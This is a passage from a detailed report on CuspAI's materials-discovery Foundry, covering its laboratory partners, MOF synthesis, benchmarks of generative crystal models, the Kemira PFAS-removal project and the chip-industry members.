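| ALCHEMI Toolkit and Toolkit-Ops | Yes, as free downloads |
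| ALCHEMI microservices | Yes, under Nvidia's product terms |
| MIRA | No, except by becoming a CuspAI customer or Foundry member |

Some of CuspAI's competitors already use Nvidia's ALCHEMI software. Lila Sciences, an American company building an AI-run laboratory for materials and biology, used an ALCHEMI microservice to look for magnetic materials without joining the Foundry. Nvidia reports that this made the first screening 50 times faster.

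CuspAI is less tied to Nvidia than the partnership might suggest. It advertises kUPS as running on CPUs, GPUs and Google's AI chips (TPUs) without code changes. However, the only GPU installation in the kUPS guide uses CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. AMD, a founding member that competes with Nvidia, would have an obvious interest in a version for its processors.

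## A*STAR and the laboratories that make and test the materials

Simulation narrows the candidates to a short list, which the network's 15 laboratories must then make and measure. A\*STAR in Singapore has said the most about its role. It announced a five-year partnership with CuspAI on the day the Foundry launched.

### The agreement with A\*STAR

CuspAI contributes its design software. A\*STAR's Institute of Materials Research and Engineering (IMRE) contributes materials scientists and autonomous laboratories, where software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. The partners are starting with semiconductors, carbon capture and advanced electronics. They also plan to work on alloys and ceramics for extreme environments, and on acoustic and photonic materials, which control sound and light, for fast communications and power management.

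IMRE houses what A\*STAR calls Southeast Asia's first fully autonomous laboratory for MOFs. The laboratory suits carbon capture well, but MOF robots usually mix solutions in small vials and cannot melt alloys or coat silicon wafers. Most of the other fields will need different equipment, and A\*STAR has not said how much of that work it will automate. IMRE also belongs to an A\*STAR platform for developing catalysts, for which researchers built automated synthesis workstations, according to A\*STAR Research's *Robot computer synergy propels a sustainable future*.

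The announcement doesn't make clear which projects have started. It mentions a "first discovery project" and then several projects in semiconductors, carbon capture and battery materials, some of which may predate the agreement. A\*STAR names no material, customer, budget or target for any of them. Some of these details may be confidential, since companies are supposed to supply the problems. Edwards says that materials designed for industrial partners can now reach synthesis and testing "within months, not years", but a material could still take years to pass the tests.

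A\*STAR also has a connection to Susumu Kitagawa, the MOF pioneer who became a CuspAI adviser in November. Its chief executive and IMRE's director both spoke when Kitagawa's Laboratory for Green Porous Materials opened in March 2024, according to the programme for iCeMS's *Lab Opening Ceremony* (2024). (iCeMS is a Kyoto University institute.)

A separate project in Singapore has a similar name, the Materials Data Foundry. The National University of Singapore and the University of Toronto run it, with about 10 million Singapore dollars, and CuspAI is not among the named partners. It will run thousands of quick experiments to learn how to manufacture new materials. Lee (2026), in *Singapore uses AI to hasten the discovery of recipes for next-gen semiconductors*, quotes Toronto's Brandon Sutherland on the reason: the gap between what AI can predict and what people can make "is only growing and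 growing". If the project shares its data, both CuspAI and its competitors could use them.

### What the other laboratories offer

The Henry Royce Institute and imec have made the general offers of equipment and expertise mentioned earlier. Most of the other laboratories have said little about their contributions:

| Laboratory | Announced contribution to the Foundry |
|---|---|
| Cambridge | Expertise in high-throughput experiments and advanced measurement |
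| Tyndall National Institute | General support only |
| ATLANT 3D, VSParticle, hte | Listed as members, without details |

At Cambridge, Shijing Sun's team is developing robotic platforms that link materials design with automated synthesis and measurement. Sun has funding for a separate project with Aron Walsh, CuspAI's chief scientific officer, to find materials with generative AI and test them in the laboratory. The University of Cambridge says researchers evaluate most generative models only with computer simulations. If the project finds that few of the proposed materials work, the result will be hard to dismiss as a competitor's criticism, because Walsh works for CuspAI.

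Tyndall is an Irish research centre for electronics. Its statement on CuspAI's website comes from Michael Nolan, whose group models materials on computers, so Tyndall may contribute simulations as well as experiments. VSParticle makes equipment for producing nanoparticles and hte tests many catalysts in parallel, so they may do similar work for the Foundry.

The Danish company ATLANT 3D builds thin films with a version of atomic layer deposition. In the ordinary method, a machine exposes a surface to a gas that sticks to it in a single layer, flushes out the excess and lets in a second gas that reacts with the layer. Each round adds roughly 0.1 nanometres, so a 10-nanometre film takes about 100 rounds. ATLANT 3D's machines deposit material at chosen spots, so one wafer can hold many different test films. The imaginary chipmaker would need something like this, since its insulator has to form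 as a thin film below 400 °C.

In June 2026, a month before the Foundry's launch, ATLANT 3D (2026) signed a memorandum with IMRE and NAMIC, a Singapore body that promotes 3D printing in industry. They plan to set up a centre in Singapore to develop thin films and other materials for chips and photonics. The centre would cover some of the work that a MOF laboratory does not. But the memorandum does not mention CuspAI, and the partners have not announced an opening date.

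### How a robot makes a MOF

A\*STAR has not explained how its MOF laboratory works, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has described a robotic platform for MOFs. *Optimal Resource Utilization for Autonomous Laboratory Orchestrators* (McDannald, Tisaranni and Joress, 2026) explains how the platform carries out solvothermal synthesis, in which the ingredients react in hot solvent inside a closed vessel. The paper's example is HKUST-1, a MOF made of copper and trimesic acid.

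1. A person dissolves copper nitrate, which supplies the metal, and trimesic acid, the linking molecule, in solvent.
2. Syringe pumps add the two solutions and some extra solvent to a glass vial, and a balance checks each amount. This takes about a minute.
3. A robot arm moves the closed vial to a preheated block within four minutes. The vial stays there for between half an hour and two days. Pressure builds up, and the copper and the linking molecules join to form solid crystals.
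4. The block cools until the solvent vapour condenses, because releasing the pressure while it is hot would be dangerous.
5. A centrifuge packs the solid at the bottom of the vial. A needle draws off the old solvent and adds fresh solvent, and ultrasound breaks up the solid. The vial then stands for a day while the fresh solvent soaks in. The platform may repeat this washing several times.
6. After a last spin in the centrifuge, the vial dries for a day in a heated block under vacuum, which empties the pores.

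NIST's schedule adds up to just over five days with a one-day reaction and three washes. Measuring the product takes about another day, because the platform itself records only the weight and colour. Each result therefore reaches the software after about six days. Robots do little to shorten this, since most of the time is spent waiting for the chemistry to finish. In *Controlling metal–organic framework crystallization via computer vision and robotic handling* (2025), a robot that prepared the solutions for a cobalt MOF saved about an hour of manual work per synthesis.

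The larger gain comes from making many samples at once. NIST's eight heating blocks hold 32 vials, but the four vials in a block share one temperature and have to come out together. The centrifuge holds six vials, and none can be added while it is spinning. McDannald and colleagues wrote a program that plans around these limits, and it scheduled 16 samples in 28 seconds. When the software later added eight more, the program fit them around the unfinished work in 1.4 seconds. MIRA's scheduling problem is harder because it has to divide work among laboratories and may have less detailed information about their machines and other commitments.

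### Why designs fail in the laboratory

One reason is that a different solid may be more stable. Suppose MIRA proposes a compound AB with an energy of −0.25 electronvolts per atom relative to pure A and pure B. The negative energy means AB is more stable than they are, but the known compounds A₃B and AB₃ both have an energy of −0.30. An equal mixture of those two contains A and B in the same ratio as AB and has a lower energy, so AB tends to break down into them. Researchers say AB is 0.05 electronvolts per atom "above the hull", where the hull is the lowest energy that any combination of known solids can reach.

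This number can mislead in both directions. Diamond is less stable than graphite, yet it lasts indefinitely at room temperature because its atoms cannot easily rearrange. Conversely, a structure with a low energy may change into another at the slightest vibration. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight*, note that such energies, usually calculated for absolute zero, are often not enough to judge whether chemists can make a material. They are even less useful for MOFs, because a framework full of empty space usually has a higher energy than denser solids made from the same ingredients, and whether it forms depends on how it is made.

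The product of a MOF synthesis can depend heavily on details of the recipe. For MOFs that combine zirconium with porphyrins (ring-shaped molecules), the amount of water and even the source of the zirconium chloride strongly affect the product, according to *Material Preparation Information File (MPIF)*, a proposed standard for reporting MOF syntheses. *Synthetic and analytical considerations for the preparation of amorphous metal–organic frameworks* reports that when Boström and colleagues had several laboratories make such MOFs in a 2024 study, only one of ten samples was the pure product.

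This makes failures hard to interpret. Suppose a candidate has a 50% chance of being makeable, and each recipe for a makeable candidate works 30% of the time. If all eight of MIRA's recipes fail, the chance that the candidate is makeable drops to about 5%, and MIRA can reasonably stop trying to make it. But if each recipe works only 10% of the time, as in the zirconium study, the chance after eight failures is still 30%. Failures from eight similar recipes would be even weaker evidence, since all eight could fail for the same reason.

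Even a successful synthesis is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Examination of Replicate Syntheses of Metal Organic Frameworks*, Sholl (2026) looked for repeat syntheses of 130 MOFs 11 to 17 years after chemists first reported them, and found none for 83% of them. The original reports may still be right, because chemists have little reason to publish a repeat. But a model trained on the CSD is learning from many materials whose synthesis may have worked only once.

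Disorder and errors in the databases also cause problems. In 2000, chemists described a compound of lutetium, nickel and tin, LuNiSn₄, in which some tin atoms seemed impossibly close together. Zhang and colleagues grew new crystals and found that the tin atoms actually form pairs, which the old description had averaged into a simple square pattern. By then the Materials Project had adopted the old structure and applied it to several related compounds, so a generative model trained on those entries learns the same mistake.

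Impurities can make a good candidate look bad. If a MOF takes up 2 millimoles of carbon dioxide per gram but 30% of the powder is a by-product that takes up none, the laboratory measures 1.4. The feedback to MIRA would then be that its prediction was too high, when the real problem was the recipe. Impurities can also make a material look better than it is. In the related gadolinium compound GdNiSn₄, Zhang and colleagues saw a sign of superconductivity and attributed it to leftover tin. An automated system that used only the electrical measurements might have reported GdNiSn₄ as a new superconductor.

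### How generative models did on a new crystal

Zhang and colleagues grew crystals of GdNiSn₄ and used X-rays to determine their structure. It is a new type, but it consists of two kinds of layer already known from other compounds. The team then tested whether two generative models could find this structure and the corrected structure of LuNiSn₄.

The first model, MatterGen, received only the chemical formula. It generated 10,000 structures for each compound, and none matched. The second, DiffCSP++, also received the crystal's symmetry and a template of the kinds of positions the atoms occupy. It had no matches at the normal tolerance either, but with a looser tolerance, 6 of its 10,000 structures matched GdNiSn₄ and 13 matched LuNiSn₄.

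DFT did much better, giving the correct structure a lower energy than the old one in every comparison, by 36 to 77 meV per atom. If a model had proposed the correct structure, a screening program would probably have ranked it above the old one. Better simulation cannot solve this problem, because it can only assess the structures a generator proposes.

The researchers don't rule out that the models could find the structure. A model that produces no matches in 10,000 attempts could still have a true match rate as high as about 1 in 3,300, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, 2 million attempts would yield about 600 matches. But a company looking for a new material usually doesn't know the formula in advance, so it would have to divide those attempts among many formulas.

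The test was also difficult, with 48 atoms in the repeating box, and it covered only two closely related compounds. Zhang and colleagues say that structure prediction has worked well for MOFs because their known building blocks and the rules for joining them narrow the search. The result is therefore more worrying for new alloys and semiconductors than for A\*STAR's work on MOFs. Nobody has published a similar test of MIRA's generators, which CuspAI trained on different data.

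### A broader test of 12 models

*LEMAT-GENBENCH* (Betala, Gleason and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 generative models for inorganic crystals, using 2,500 structures from each model except one, which had only 1,000 available. The main score counts structures that are stable, different from one another and absent from a database of about 5 million known and calculated materials. A second score covers structures up to 0.1 electronvolts per atom above the hull, which chemists can sometimes make.

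The table shows four of the models and a simple alternative that puts random elements into known crystal patterns while balancing the electric charges.

| Source of structures | New | Stable, unique and new | Slightly above the hull, unique and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLaID++ | 24.2% | 22 of 2,500 | 7.8% |
| WyFormer-DFT | 66.4% | 7 of 2,500 | 8.3% |
| DiffCSP++ | 62.0% | 4 of 2,500 | 5.3% |
| MatterGen | 70.5% | 2 of 2,500 | 15.8% |
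| Random elements in known patterns | 94.5% | 3 of 2,500 | 14.1% |

No model scored above 1% on the main measure. PLaID++ did best, but mostly by staying close to known materials. MatterGen did only slightly better than the random method on the second measure. That comparison slightly favors the random method, because a machine-learned potential had already removed its less stable structures. But a company could run the same filter, so the random method is a real alternative.

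If a score is 1%, some of the other 99% of materials may still be possible to make. When Betala and colleagues ran their test on materials that chemists have made, it classed only 2.2% as stable and another 63.2% as slightly above the hull, so it would have rejected about a third of them. The test uses three machine-learned potentials, including UMA, and no laboratory work.

Low success rates also matter less for software than for laboratories. At PLaID++'s rate, 2 million structures would include about 17,600 that pass the main test, far more than any laboratory could make. How many of the five or ten final candidates turn out to exist matters more for the Foundry, and a computer benchmark cannot measure that.

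### What autonomous laboratories have found

The best-known attempt to measure it was the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. In 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. *Artificial intelligence-driven autonomous laboratory for accelerating chemical discovery* describes how the A-Lab chose targets by calculation and generated recipes with machine learning. Robots made the powders, and software identified the products and decided how to improve the recipes.

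Leeman and colleagues reviewed the results in 2024 and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found errors in the automated analysis of the X-ray data and argued that many of the products were disordered versions of known compounds. For example, a calculation may predict a crystal in which two metals alternate in a regular order, while in the real powder they are mixed at random. The two forms have nearly the same main X-ray peaks, and only a few weak extra peaks distinguish the ordered one. A program that does not check for those peaks will report the disordered powder as a new material. Leslie Schoop of Princeton University worked on both this critique and the test by Zhang and colleagues, so the two are not fully independent.

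The robots did make the powders, and the criticism was mostly about how the powders were identified. Many autonomous laboratories judge a product with a single built-in instrument, whereas chemists usually check it in several ways. Chemspeed's *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry* (2025) describes mobile robots that carry samples from a synthesis machine to two instruments, one for weighing molecules and one for examining their structure. This should make misidentification less likely, though the method was used on molecules, and crystals would need other instruments.

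Autonomous laboratories have since spread to more kinds of material. In July 2026, AZoM's *Smart Laboratories Use Autonomous Technology to Uncover New Scientific Material* reported a discovery made using robotics and AI. In September, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology presented a platform that can study thousands of variants of thin-film materials for solar cells and similar devices, according to *Automated Lab Speeds Up Material Development*. The work closest to A\*STAR's is *ActMOF* (2026), which maps MOF synthesis with active learning, a method in which software chooses the experiments likely to be most informative.

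Some researchers are working on better records. *Quantitative control and recording of materials-synthesis processes using an automated experimentation platform* (2026) warns that autonomous systems have become increasingly complex. It describes a fairly simple platform that mixes two solutions to make ZIF-8, a common MOF, and automatically records the process. Such records may be more useful to the Foundry than another discovery, because if a recipe fails in Singapore and works in Cambridge, MIRA needs a record of exactly what each laboratory did. A\*STAR and CuspAI do not appear to have announced a material from their own work yet, and the best evidence for one would be a successful repeat in a second laboratory.

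### One laboratory or a network

Some of CuspAI's competitors, including the American start-ups Lila Sciences and Periodic Labs, are building their own automated laboratories. CuspAI argues in its launch release, which North American Clean Energy carried, that a network avoids the physical limits of "a single, isolated laboratory".

The network's range is a clear advantage, because the Foundry's members want chip films, catalysts, porous solids and solar cells, and one company would need a great deal of money and many specialists to make and test them all. Much of the network's equipment already exists. NC State University's *SDL Futures Workshop Report* (2025) also favours large collaborations that combine different expertise and techniques, but says they need a certain level of automation and accessible design.

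Making and testing materials in a single laboratory is likely to be faster than splitting the work between two. NIST's platform could complete about 59 rounds of learning a year if it finished and measured each batch before starting the next, but only 13 if each batch also had to spend a week in the post and two weeks in a queue at another laboratory. Overlapping the batches would produce more samples, but the software would have to choose each new batch without the latest results.

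Consistent measurements are also easier to get from one set of instruments. Suppose one laboratory measures a thermal conductivity of 26 for one candidate film, and another laboratory measures 24 for a second candidate. If the two laboratories measure 20 and 17 respectively for the same reference film, the first candidate is 30% better than the reference and the second is 41% better. MIRA should then rank the second higher, even though its raw measurement is lower. The network could correct for such differences by sending reference samples to every laboratory, though this would take some extra work.

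CuspAI has to agree schedules and record-keeping with public institutes and universities that have other customers and their own research. Without their agreement, it cannot change the schedule overnight or insist that staff record every failure, as a company could in its own laboratory. CuspAI has not said how much time any of them has reserved for the Foundry.

A company that works on one family of materials and can afford the equipment would probably do better with its own laboratory. CuspAI has promised to serve many industries at once, so a network makes more sense for it, especially if each project stays in one place for as long as possible. In carbon capture, for example, IMRE could make and measure the MOFs through many quick rounds and send only the best few to other laboratories for repeat synthesis and special tests. This would keep most of the speed of a single laboratory if IMRE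 can do the routine measurements on site.

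## Kemira and materials that remove PFAS from water

In the Foundry's launch release, CuspAI presents one customer project as its track record. Kemira, a Finnish company that sells chemicals for water treatment and papermaking, wanted materials that remove PFAS from water. After six months, the two companies had about 20 candidates, all MOFs. CuspAI calls them "validated" in the release, but three days before the launch Kemira described testing as the next phase. Neither company appears to have said that anyone had made any of the materials.

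The partnership became public in July 2025. Water Online's *Kemira and CuspAI Forge Strategic Partnership to Pioneer AI-Driven Materials Innovation* (2025) reports that the partnership would focus first on computer-based ("in silico") development and would also train Kemira's staff in AI. According to Kemira's *New AI-Designed Materials Show Promising Potential to Remove "Forever Chemicals"* (2026), the company wanted to remove three kinds of PFAS (GenX, PFBS and PFOS) from water that contains less than one part per billion of them. The materials had to be stable in water, environmentally compatible, possible to synthesise and cost-effective.

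### PFAS and the legal limits

PFAS are a large family of synthetic chemicals in which fluorine atoms surround a carbon chain. Industry has used them since the 1940s. The carbon-fluorine bond is so strong that PFAS hardly break down in the environment, and they can build up in the human body. Each of the three molecules in the brief has a fluorinated tail that repels water and a head that carries a negative charge when dissolved.

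The limits below are in parts per trillion. One part per trillion is about a nanogram per litre of water.

| Molecule | Tail | US limit set in 2024 | EU limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFOS | Eight carbons | 4 | Counts towards a limit of 100 for the sum of 20 PFAS |
| PFBS | Four carbons | Only as part of a mixture | Counts towards the same 100 |
| GenX | Short, with an oxygen atom in the chain | 10, and as part of a mixture | Counts only towards a limit of 500 for all PFAS |

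Kemira cites the American limits as a reason for the project, but in May 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced plans to loosen them. It said it would keep the PFOS limit but give water companies until 2031 to meet it, two years longer than before, and that it intended to withdraw the limits on GenX and on mixtures containing PFBS. PFOS would then be the only one of Kemira's three molecules with a federal limit, though some states have their own rules. Michigan, for example, has limited GenX and PFBS since 2020.

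The EU limits have applied since January 2026. Member states may use either measure or both, and some set stricter limits. Sweden allows only 4 parts per trillion for the sum of four PFAS, including PFOS. The University of Gothenburg's *Can Nobel Prize-winning MOFs help solve the PFAS problem* points out that previously acceptable water may now exceed the limits, and owners of private wells have to deal with this themselves.

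All these limits are far below the one part per billion (1,000 parts per trillion) in Kemira's brief. A material that cut PFOS from 900 parts per trillion to 500 would be removing it at "sub-parts-per-billion concentrations", yet the water would still contain 125 times the American limit. Kemira surely wants cleaner water than that, but it has not published how clean the treated water must be.

### How activated carbon and MOFs hold PFAS

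Most waterworks that remove PFAS use granular activated carbon, a charcoal-like material full of tiny pores. Water flows through a deep bed of it, and the fluorinated tails of PFAS molecules stick to the pore walls because they have little attraction to water. This works well for PFOS, but PFBS and GenX have shorter tails and stick less firmly, so they break through (start to come out of the far end of the bed) sooner. Natural organic matter from soil and plants also takes up space in the pores.

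Activated carbon and ion-exchange resins are the two common choices for removing PFAS from water. Both have limited capacity and slow uptake, according to Dutta, Azpitarte Aretxabaleta and colleagues in *Fungal chitin nanofibril-MOF hybrids for PFAS remediation in water*. But activated carbon is cheap, it removes many other pollutants, and operators have decades of experience with it.

A MOF could in principle hold both ends of the molecule. A positively charged group in the pore attracts the head, and a fluorinated or other water-repelling group attracts the tail. The pore must also be wide enough for PFOS, which is slightly more than a nanometre long. Chemists have tried this with a family of MOFs that mix two linkers, one with amine groups for the head and one with small fluorinated groups for the tail.

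A MOF has to attract the tail of a PFAS molecule as well as the head, because drinking water contains many other negative ions. In water with 100 parts per trillion of PFOS and 48 milligrams per litre of sulfate, an ordinary sulfate level, sulfate ions outnumber PFOS ions by about 2.5 million to one. In the simplest model, a site that can hold either ion holds both equally often only if it binds PFOS 2.5 million times more strongly, a difference of about 37 kilojoules per mole at 25 °C. The short tails of PFBS and GenX therefore make them harder targets for a MOF too, though the University of Gothenburg describes MOFs as promising for shorter PFAS.

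These preferences are also hard to calculate. A program has to estimate how much energy the PFAS molecule gains when it leaves the water and how much the displaced water gains or loses. Potentials such as UMA already make sizeable errors for small gas molecules in unfamiliar MOFs.

### Where 300 trillion structures come from

Kemira reports that the project explored about 300 trillion possible structures. This sounds like an enormous amount of work, but a few ordinary choices are enough to produce such a number. Here is an invented example that happens to reach it exactly:

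| Choice | Options | Combinations so far |
|---|---|---|
| Metal node | 50 | 50 |
| Pattern in which nodes and linkers connect | 20 | 1,000 |
| Backbone of the linker | 300 | 300,000 |
| Chemical group at each of nine positions on the linker | 10 per position, or 1 billion in all | 300 trillion |

Nearly all of the total comes from the last row. A tenth position would raise the total to 3 quadrillion, but the chemist would know no more about PFAS. The number of distinct materials would be lower, because some combinations are the same linker reversed and others do not fit together.

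CuspAI has not published how it arrived at its figure of 300 trillion. In its notes to editors, Kemira says that possible MOFs in general number "hundreds of trillions". The figure may therefore be an estimate of how many MOFs CuspAI's software could describe, in which case it could also apply to a project on carbon capture.

Nobody could have simulated all the structures in six months, which would have meant processing 19 million a second. UMA's latest small version runs 24 steps a second on one Nvidia H100 processor, so calculating the energy of each structure just once would take nearly 800,000 H100s running for the whole six months. Finding how strongly a MOF binds a molecule takes many such calculations. They would run faster on smaller structures, but not by enough to make simulating them all feasible.

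The search must have been guided or have used samples, and both can be done well. In the invented example, a program could start with one MOF and test the options for one choice at a time, keeping the others fixed. That takes 50 + 20 + 300 + 9 × 10 = 460 tests. If the choices had independent effects, this would find the best of the 300 trillion MOFs. In a real MOF the choices affect one another, since a bulky group can block a pore that another group depends on. But the program could repeat the procedure from ten starting points with only 4,600 tests. A generative model could narrow the search further.

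Even a random sample of 5,000 structures has a better than 99% chance of including at least one from the best 0.1%, whether the space contains a million structures or 300 trillion. The size of the space therefore does not show how good the final candidates are or how hard they were to find.

### From 5,000 designs to 20

The more informative number is the roughly 5,000 designs that CuspAI delivered with "full property data" for the three PFAS molecules. Over six months, that is about 27 designs a day, or 82 design-molecule pairs a day. A company with good software and a modest number of processors could plausibly work at this rate. Kemira has not said which properties the data cover, how accurate they are, or whether the calculations included sulfate and organic matter.

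The companies then kept about 20 designs, or one in 250. Sampo Lahtinen, Kemira's head of research and innovation, says the teams evaluated every candidate "against real industrial requirements". Kemira's experience was probably most useful at this stage, because its chemists know which ingredients are affordable and what a waterworks will accept. The cut-offs are not public, and Kemira does not name the metals or linkers in the 20 designs.

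Twenty candidates is a sensible number to make and test in a laboratory. If each independently has a 10% chance of being makeable and working in real water, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%. If each has a 2% chance, it falls to 33%. The odds could be worse if the 20 are variations on a few designs, because one flaw could then rule out several at once.

CuspAI's Foundry release also compares the six months with the years that "this process" previously took Kemira. The comparison is unfair if those years included making and testing materials, since the six months seem to cover only the design phase. Kemira announced the results more than ten months after it announced the partnership, so some of that time went on other things. The six-month figure also appeared before the project had reported any results. Kemira's 2025 release, as published by Water Online, said that AI could cut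 discovery from up to a decade to "as little as six months".

Still, the result seems useful. Kemira got a short list it considered worth developing and says it is planning further projects with CuspAI on other classes of material, though it has not announced how much it is spending.

### What "validated" means here

The descriptions of the project became more impressive as other people repeated them, though not in every case:

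| Source | What happened to the 300 trillion | What the 20 or so are |
|---|---|---|
| Kemira, May 2026 | "Explored" | "Selected priority candidates" |
| WaterWorld, a trade publication, May 2026 | "Evaluated" | Priority materials for further testing |
| Foundry release, July 2026 | "Screen" | "Validated novel candidates" |
| Kleiner Perkins, in *CuspAI* | Starting point for narrowing the field | "Candidate designs now advancing into development" |

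WaterWorld had some excuse, because Kemira also writes in its release that the project "evaluated" a record number of structures, without saying how many. The change from "selected" to "validated" matters more, because a reader who sees "validated" next to a new material will probably assume that somebody made it and it worked.

The full phrase in the release, which North American Clean Energy carried, is "twenty validated novel candidates for further testing and validation". If the candidates still need validation, "validated" must mean something weaker. CuspAI may mean that it checked the designs with more accurate simulations, or that they met Kemira's industrial criteria. Both checks would be worthwhile, and computational scientists sometimes use the word this way, but CuspAI does not explain it in the release, and customers for a water filter would expect the stronger meaning. MIT J-WAFS's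 *Machine learning-guided ligand design of PolyMOC gels for PFAS removal* describes another project that uses AI to choose materials for removing PFAS, in which the researchers plan to validate the best ones in realistic water samples.

The public evidence suggests that the 20 candidates were still computer designs when the Foundry launched. The partnership started with computer work, and in May Kemira called the completed work the "discovery phase". On 17 July, three days before the launch, Kemira wrote in its *Half-Year Financial Report* (2026) that the project "is now advancing to a development and testing phase". A chemist may already have made one or two of the MOFs in a preliminary trial, but a success would have been an obvious thing to mention in any of these documents.

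Neither company appears to have announced laboratory results since May. In October, BusinessGreen interviewed Lahtinen about the 300 trillion structures for *How Kemira is harnessing AI to help remove 'forever chemicals'* (2026). A lack of results after six months is not a bad sign by itself. Chemists may need that long to find recipes for 20 new MOFs, and Kemira may want to file patents before it publishes anything.

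### What a usable product still needs

The first laboratory tests will show whether the MOFs form and whether they hold PFAS in clean water. A product then has to work at the scale of a waterworks. A plant that treats 10 million litres a day, enough for a medium-sized town, would receive only one gram of PFOS a day if the water contained 100 parts per trillion.

It might seem that a few kilograms of a good MOF would last for years. But when the concentration is this low, the amount a material holds is roughly proportional to the concentration:

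*q* = *K*d × *C*

*q* is the amount of PFOS per kilogram of material, *C* is the concentration in the water, and *K*d measures how strongly the material binds PFOS relative to water. With a *K*d of 100,000 litres per kilogram, a kilogram of MOF holds only 10 milligrams of PFOS when it reaches equilibrium with the incoming water. A kilogram can therefore clean about 100,000 litres, so the plant would use 100 kilograms a day, or 36.5 tonnes a year. If *K*d were ten times higher, the plant would need 3.65 tonnes a year. Laboratory tests of a MOF in concentrated PFAS solution can show a much larger capacity, but this gives little indication of how long a filter will last.

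Kemira would need to make tonnes of the MOF, while a first synthesis usually yields less than a gram. Some encouraging evidence comes from another company, framergy, which developed titanium MOFs that capture PFAS and help destroy them. The EPA, which funded the project, reports that the MOFs kept their structure and capacity when framergy made them in multi-kilogram amounts. The company cut the cost by making its own linker and using larger batches. Kemira's candidates will have other linkers and perhaps other metals, so they may be easier or harder to scale up.

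The powder also has to be shaped so that water can flow through it, because a bed of fine MOF crystals would clog. Manufacturers can press it into pellets with a binder, but the binder adds weight and can block pores. Dutta and colleagues combined MOFs with fine fibres of chitin from fungi and examined a trade-off between performance and sustainability.

River water contains organic matter, sulfate, chloride and other PFAS, and their levels change with the seasons. The usual way to measure a material's capacity in real water is to run the water through a small column of it for weeks or months and record when each PFAS breaks through. Carbon already removes PFOS fairly well but is weaker on PFBS and GenX, so tests of a MOF should give those two the most attention.

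A MOF that slowly dissolves could add more pollution than it removes. If a kilogram loses 1% of its weight while cleaning 100,000 litres, the water picks up an average of 100 micrograms of material per litre, 1,000 times the weight of the PFOS in the incoming water. The harm depends on what dissolves, and some metals and linkers are fairly harmless. But a linker with a small fluorinated group could itself count as a PFAS under the OECD's broad definition. The MIT project avoids this problem by using materials without fluorine. Kemira asked for environmentally compatible chemistry, so CuspAI may have excluded such linkers, though it has not said so. In the United States, the product would also need to meet a standard that limits what it releases into drinking water.

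Operators can regenerate used carbon in a furnace at around 800 °C or more, which drives off the pollutants and restores the pores. Most MOFs would break down well below that temperature, so they need a gentler method, such as washing with salt water or alcohol. Washing leaves a small volume of concentrated PFAS solution that someone then has to destroy. As with the carbon dioxide sponge, stronger binding also makes it harder to remove what the MOF has captured.

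The cost of filter materials can be compared by dividing each material's price by the amount of water it cleans over its whole life. Suppose that carbon costs €2 a kilogram and the MOF costs €40. The MOF would then have to clean 20 times as much water per kilogram, either in one use or through repeated regeneration, to match carbon on material cost. Fewer replacements would save labour, and a smaller bed could fit into an existing building. But a very selective MOF would not remove pesticides or bad tastes, so some waterworks would have to keep their carbon and add the MOF after it.

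In the meantime, Kemira is investing in carbon. Its *Annual Report 2025* describes activated carbon as a key strategic growth area and includes plans for a plant in Helsingborg, Sweden, to reactivate used carbon. Kemira is planning another in Tarragona, Spain, for about €20 million, which it expects to open at the end of 2029. The company does not seem to be counting on a quick replacement for carbon, but these plans don't mean it has little faith in the MOFs. Waterworks need to meet the new limits now, and Kemira cannot sell them a material that nobody has tested.

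The project may also lead to adsorbents other than MOFs. Kemira says it found new "functional group chemistries" that it could develop into a broader range of adsorption products. If one of these groups holds PFBS or GenX well, Kemira could try attaching it to a polymer or resin. This might lose some of the MOF's precision, but polymers and resins are already common in water treatment and would be easier to make by the tonne.

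## Chip makers and their suppliers

Chip companies are the Foundry's largest industrial group, with 14 of the 31 industrial and technology partners even without counting Nvidia. This is probably partly because chipmakers need so little of a new material that they can afford an exotic one if it makes chips faster or cooler. A film of ruthenium 10 nanometres thick across a standard 300-millimetre wafer weighs about 9 milligrams, and a wafer of advanced chips sells for many thousands of dollars. A waterworks, by contrast, would buy a new PFAS filter by the tonne, so its price per kilogram could determine whether it sells.

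The group formed quickly. When Edwards spoke to Fortune (2025) about the $100 million round, CuspAI was still looking for semiconductor partners. Over the following year, it shifted its focus from carbon capture and water to chips, according to a Bloomberg report in The Star, *British AI startup targets new materials* (2026). Edwards attributed the shift to demand from chipmakers and their suppliers, who he said were "frantically searching for new materials". He has an interest in saying so, but the US government is also funding the search. In June 2026, the Commerce Department awarded $500 million to SandboxAQ, a CuspAI competitor, to invent chip materials free of PFAS and rare earths (Stan, 2026, *SandboxAQ wins $500M US award to find chip materials*).

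### What each company has offered

A designer draws the circuits of a chip, and a manufacturer builds it with machines from equipment makers and chemicals from materials suppliers. The Foundry has members at every stage. The table draws on statements from CuspAI's website and one from ASMPT (2026).

| Stage | Member | What it has publicly offered | Target it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | AMD | No statement | None |
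| Manufacturing | Kioxia | Nothing specific | Memory materials |
| | Samsung, VisionPower | No statement | None |
| Equipment | Applied Materials | Expertise in chipmaking processes | Faster development, but no particular material |
| | Lam Research | Expertise in chipmaking processes | None |
| | Tokyo Electron | Collaboration | None |
| | ASMPT | Engineers' judgement of which discoveries matter | None, though it mentions advanced packaging |
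| | Hitachi High-Tech | No statement | None |
| Materials | Resonac | A "materials perspective" | Sustainable, high-performance materials |
| | Fujifilm | Help in shaping a new way of doing research | Next-generation materials |
| | Qnity | Collaboration | Advanced electronics |
| | JSR, Merck | No statement | None |
| Research | imec | Experimental equipment and computing knowledge | Chips, energy systems and sustainable technologies |

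Kioxia has the narrowest target, but it is still broad because a memory chip contains insulators, conductors and layers that store charge. The six companies without a statement may have detailed plans, but the launch list doesn't describe any.

The list also lacks some important manufacturers. AMD designs processors, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes its most advanced ones. TSMC is not a founding member, so AMD would have to persuade it to adopt any new material. Samsung is the only founding member that mass-produces leading-edge processors. VisionPower, a new joint venture in Singapore between Vanguard and NXP, will make analogue and power-management chips, according to SEMI, the industry's trade association. VisionPower's website describes a manufacturing process from the 130-nanometre generation, so the company probably needs different materials from one making the smallest transistors.

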